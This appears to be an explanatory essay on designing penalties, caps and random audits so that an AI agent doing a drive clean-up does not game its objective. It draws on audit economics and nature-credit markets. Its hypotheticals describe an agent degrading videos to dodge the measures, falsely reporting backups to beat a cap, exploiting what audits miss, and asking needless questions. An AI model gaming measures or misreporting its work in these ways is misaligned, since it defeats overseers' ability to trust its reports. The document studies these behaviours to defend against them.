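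In the model, a firm doesn't know how much harm it does until it pays for an estimate, which contains some error. It can report that estimate, report a lower figure or stay silent. A lower figure attracts customers and, if it is below a certain level, qualifies the firm for cheaper loans. A consumer watchdog sometimes makes its own rougher measurement and publicly accuses the firm if the report looks too low. A lender sometimes compares the report with the firm's own records and imposes a larger penalty if they differ. The firm has no incentive to under-report if, for every lower figure it could report, the extra sales and cheaper loans are worth no more than the rise in expected sanctions.

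With a single checker, this reduces to

p × q × F > g

where p is the chance of an audit, q is the chance that an audit detects a lie, F is what the liar then loses and g is the gain from lying. Suppose an AI agent can save 10 points by hiding a file it damaged. If auditors check one job in 20 and detect 80 per cent of lies, the penalty has to exceed

10/(0.05 × 0.8) = 250 points

If they check half of all jobs, 25 points is enough.

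Auditors also accuse honest agents by mistake. If they do so in a fraction f of audits, lying raises the expected penalty by only p × (q − f) × F. If f is 30 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 400 points instead of 250. At 400 points, an honest agent would lose an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × 400 = 6 points per job to false accusations, and might do better to refuse the work.

Yu and colleagues give four conditions for a credible metric, which also apply to an AI agent. Measurement has to be cheap, so that auditors can check often. It also has to be precise enough for an audit to distinguish lies from bad luck. The metric has to be informative enough for customers and lenders to care about the result. Finally, the list of permitted metrics has to be short, or firms will report whichever one makes them look best. Yu and colleagues argue for this last condition only in words, because their model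 has a single metric.

The model also shows why a firm might prefer not to measure. If the law requires a report but not a measurement, a firm that never measures has no records that could contradict its report. An agent could benefit in the same way by not checking which programs depend on a file before deleting it. The designer should therefore have the system log every change and run the checks whether or not the agent asks for them.

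This is a theoretical model with no estimates of real audit rates or fines, so it can show which changes favour honesty but not how large they must be. Yu also co-founded a company that sells DNA-based wildlife surveys, though he has no part in running it. A large but rare penalty may also work less well on a learning agent than the formula suggests. If one job in 20 is audited and audits detect 80 per cent of lies, the chance that 20 lies in a row go unpunished is 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44. An agent that learns by trial and error could therefore learn to lie before it was ever penalised.

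### Five rules from nature markets

Honest reports are of little use if the market counts the wrong thing. zu Ermgassen, Swinfield and colleagues, in *Five rules for scientifically-credible nature markets*, reviewed schemes that sell credits for improving or protecting nature. They propose that a market should

- use a metric that tracks the outcome people want
- assume that a gain would have happened anyway until there is good evidence otherwise
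- account for harm that moves elsewhere
- publish enough data for outsiders to check the results
- detect and punish failures over the long term.

None of the large markets they assessed met all five. They agreed on the questions among themselves, and they all do occasional consulting on market design, but the finding fits the separate evaluations of individual markets. Some markets do much better than others. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *How to make sure the nature credits you buy are real*, the US wetland market now creates nearly as much wetland each year as developers destroy.

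Yu and colleagues fit these rules into their own conditions. They treat the first three as parts of having enough information and argue that the other two depend on cheap measurement.

Harm that moves elsewhere is easy to overlook when designing a penalty. If a project turns a farm back into forest, someone may clear other land to grow the food the farm used to produce. Similarly, an agent told to free space on one drive could move everything to another team's drive and fill it. If we measured only the first drive, we would count this as a success.

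The rule about the long term is a reason to delay credit. In the US wetland system, most credits become available within three years of a project's start, although the wetlands' condition often declines later. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues prefer to release credits only after the gain has appeared, and want regulators to be able to take credits back.

They also suggest a correction for markets where many gains aren't real. If only 20 per cent of the claimed gain is real, the administrator could hold four credits in reserve for each one sold. This corrects the average error, but sellers don't offer an average selection of projects, because those that would have gone ahead anyway are the cheapest to supply and tend to crowd out the rest.

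A ban on trading avoids the need for such a correction. In New Zealand, the first guardrail in *Eight guardrails for voluntary biodiversity credit markets* (Greenhalgh, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is such a ban: nobody should use the credits to compensate for losses elsewhere.

### Secret, random and varied measures

Another way to prevent gaming is to make the measure harder to predict. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews several ways to do this and the drawbacks of each, mostly with examples from schools and workplaces.

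People can't aim at a measure they don't know about, but Manheim warns that a measure becomes less secret as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. An agent in training may receive millions of rewards, so it could learn a secret measure quickly. The measure is more likely to stay secret if designers use it only for testing, as Wainwright and Eckersley did with their side-effect score in SafeLife, and replace it once they have used the results to change the agent.

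Random weights also make gaming less rewarding, according to Manheim, but they do little against an agent that maximises its average reward. Suppose a coin toss after the work decides whether losses d₁ and d₂ have weights of 1 and 3 or of 3 and 1. The average penalty is 2d₁ + 2d₂, the same as with fixed weights of 2. Auditing randomly chosen jobs is more useful, because a designer can then check a few jobs thoroughly instead of all of them badly.

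A designer can also decide part of the measure after the work is done, and discard any component that someone has gamed. Manheim's main concerns are that this looks unfair and delays feedback. The delay probably matters more for an agent, since the agent will find it harder to learn which action caused the penalty.

Manheim's advice to use several different measures is mostly compatible with Yu and colleagues' preference for very few. Yu and colleagues worry about a firm that can choose which measures to use, whereas Manheim's designer can apply all of them every time. An agent's objective can safely have several components if the agent cannot choose which ones count. Adding measures still won't help if the same trick defeats them all.

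Limits need care too. Manheim cites the observation that after regulators capped flight crews' working hours, airlines treated the cap as a target. Some crews may now work longer than before. He also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a measure, how people could cheat it.

### Freeing 200 gigabytes

This objective combines these parts. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are illustrative. A company's shared drive is nearly full, and an agent has to free 200 gigabytes. The agent earns 100 points for doing so and loses one point for each hour of work. Space doesn't count as freed if the agent has only moved the files to another crowded drive.

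Before the agent gets the task, an administrator takes a snapshot of the drive and stores it where the agent can't change it. This snapshot is the baseline. While the agent works, a program adds any changes that other people make to the baseline. The administrator keeps the snapshot for 90 days. After that, only a list of the files remains, with a fingerprint for each file, a short code that changes if the file's content does.

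The staff choose three things to protect, and an independent program scores each from 0 to 100 every day:

- **Working files:** the percentage of files opened in the past year that still open normally, with a floor of 90.
- **Records:** the percentage of legally required documents that are intact, with a floor of 100.
- **Scheduled jobs:** the percentage of the 50 programs using the drive that still run, with a floor of 95.

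The agent's score is

score = 100 − h − 0.1 × Σᵢ Σₜ max(bᵢₜ − sᵢₜ, 0)

where h is the number of hours worked, bᵢₜ is the baseline score of component i on day t and sᵢₜ is its actual score. The sum runs over the year after the work, so a loss costs more the longer it lasts. Only losses count, so faster scheduled jobs can't make up for missing records.

Without the floors, the agent could still cause a severe but short loss. Stopping all 50 scheduled jobs for a day would add a penalty of only 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so the agent would do it to save 11 hours. The floors forbid this unless a person agrees. The penalty also applies above the floors, so the agent has no reason to treat them as targets.

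Irreversible loss has its own cap. The agent must ask a person before it destroys or alters more than 20 files that have no lasting exact copy. Temporary files that programs can rebuild don't count. Sending a file outside the company does count, since no backup can undo that. The cap is set in files rather than gigabytes because one gigabyte can hold 10,000 contracts of 100 kilobytes each. Waghmare and Sufi accept that a saved copy makes an action reversible only if someone declares what the copy covers, how to restore it and how long it will last, and confirms that it exists before the agent acts.

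The agent submits its plan before it starts, and the program estimates the score. A plan alone isn't enough protection. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling agents to list their intended changes before acting lowered task success by 2 to 7 percentage points, but clearly reduced unauthorised changes in only one of three models. An administrator therefore audits one job in ten at random, 60 days after the work is done, by trying to restore some of the files the agent claims to have saved. An agent that fails the audit loses 100 points.

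### Scoring three plans

One plan is to delete everything that nobody has opened for two years. This takes an hour, but it destroys 6 per cent of the legally required records and stops one scheduled job for ten days.

A more careful plan is to delete duplicates and temporary files and move finished projects to an archive with plenty of space. This takes eight hours. Afterwards, 4 per cent of the working files don't open normally for five days, and one scheduled job fails for a day.

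The third plan games the measure by replacing 260 gigabytes of the company's videos with low-quality versions that take up 60. Every video still opens under its old name, so all three components stay at 100 even though the original picture quality is lost.

In the table, a point-day is a loss of one percentage point for one day.

| Plan | Hours | Loss (point-days) | Files lost for good | Score | Limits it breaks |
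|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old files | 1 | 2,210 | 30,000 | −122 | Records floor and cap |
| Remove duplicates and archive | 8 | 22 | 0 | 89.8 | None |
| Shrink the videos | 3 | 0 | 900 | 97 | Cap |

The penalty for lost use is enough to deter the agent from deleting the old files, but it doesn't detect the damage to the videos. Only the cap prevents the agent from choosing the plan that damages them, because it compares each file's exact content with the snapshot and so works even if nobody thought of picture quality.

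A determined agent could try to get round the cap. It could copy the original videos to a temporary server that erases everything after 30 days, and report that it had saved them permanently. This takes another hour, so the plan scores 96, which is 6.2 points more than the careful plan. The audit now has to prevent the lie. If it detects 90 per cent of false claims and wrongly fails 5 per cent of honest agents, lying raises the expected penalty by

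0.1 × (0.9 − 0.05) × 100 = 8.5 points

This is more than the 6.2 points the agent would gain. Allowing for audits, the careful plan has an expected score of 89.3 and the dishonest one 87. If the administrator audited only one job in 20, the increase would fall to 4.25 points and the dishonest plan would have the higher expected score. The audit happens before the snapshot expires, so an administrator who catches the lie can also restore the videos.

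### What the objective still gets wrong

The careful plan could do serious harm that the objective doesn't measure. Suppose every employee can read the archive, and one of the finished projects contains a list of salaries. The file opens normally, its content hasn't changed and it hasn't left the company, so the plan still scores 89.8. The designer could add a component that tracks who can read each file, but the objective would still omit other harms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that an agent which keeps optimising will exploit such omissions.

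The objective can also block useful changes. If a former customer asks the company to erase her personal data, deleting all 60 of her files exceeds the cap, and the snapshot preserves the data for another 90 days. A person can approve the deletion and remove the files from the snapshot, but reviewing such requests takes staff time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent. Their gate, which requires a person's approval for actions the agent can't exactly reverse, would have required it 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who face that many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

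Agents can ask too often even without a gate. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that, on clear requests, models asked a needless question and changed nothing in 2.6 to 17.3 per cent of runs. A cautious objective could push an agent towards the upper end of that range.

A capable agent will also search for loopholes much more thoroughly than a developer does. A developer has to pay each extra ecologist, but an agent can generate thousands of plans with little effort. Suppose all its plans are equally good, and the program's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the agent picks the best-looking of three plans, the estimate for that plan will be too high by about 1.7 points on average. With 1,000 plans it will be about 6.5 points too high, and with a million about 9.7. A real loophole could inflate the estimate by much more than any random error.

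The designer can reduce this effect by having a second program score only the chosen plan. If the two programs make unrelated errors, the second estimate will be right on average. This doesn't help if both make the same mistake, such as checking that a video opens without looking at the picture. Manheim's suggestion of setting a standard instead of rewarding the maximum may help more. If every plan that scores at least 85 earned the same reward, the agent could stop at the careful plan and would have no reason to look for a trick that scored higher, but it would also have less reason to look for a plan that was truly better.

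Random audits have a similar limit. The calculation assumes that an audit detects 90 per cent of false claims, but an agent that understood the audit would look for the kinds it misses. If the agent found a lie that audits detected only half the time, the expected penalty would rise by just 4.5 points, and the agent would again gain more from lying than it expected to lose. The administrator would have to keep changing the tests.

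### Offices and ecosystems compared

An office drive is in some ways much easier to measure than a meadow. A program can compare every file with the snapshot in a few hours, without the sampling error or disputed species identifications of a meadow survey. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, anyone with the recorded actions can reproduce each verdict without access to a working office system. Yu and colleagues note that when a firm and its auditor use the same map, the noise between their measurements almost disappears. A shared snapshot similarly removes most of the noise between an agent's measurements and its auditor's, though both will still be wrong if the component measures the wrong thing.

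An agent can know that a file has changed without knowing whether the change matters. An ecologist can learn from hundreds of streams which fish disappear first, but a file called "final_v2" could be rubbish in one office and the only signed contract in another. Even people who can see the whole situation are often uncertain. The volunteers who checked the lists in *Task Success Is Not Enough* answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 cases.

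Damage is also harder to undo than the existence of backups suggests. Waghmare and Sufi list 203 tools that change something, and in their draft labels they classed 115 of them as irreversible. Some actions that look reversible are not. For example, they had labelled saving a set of changes in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their work, as exactly reversible, but in tests the documented way to undo it failed to restore a merge that had been in progress.

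Few systems for long-running agents offer any way to undo mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found such a method in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment, were even rarer.

A damaged meadow may also recover by itself, as the footpath example assumed it would over ten years, but a deleted file won't. The time limit on an office snapshot therefore matters more than anything comparable in ecology. For 90 days, the administrator can reverse almost any loss on the drive. After that, the administrator can use the fingerprints to prove that a file is gone, but not to restore it.
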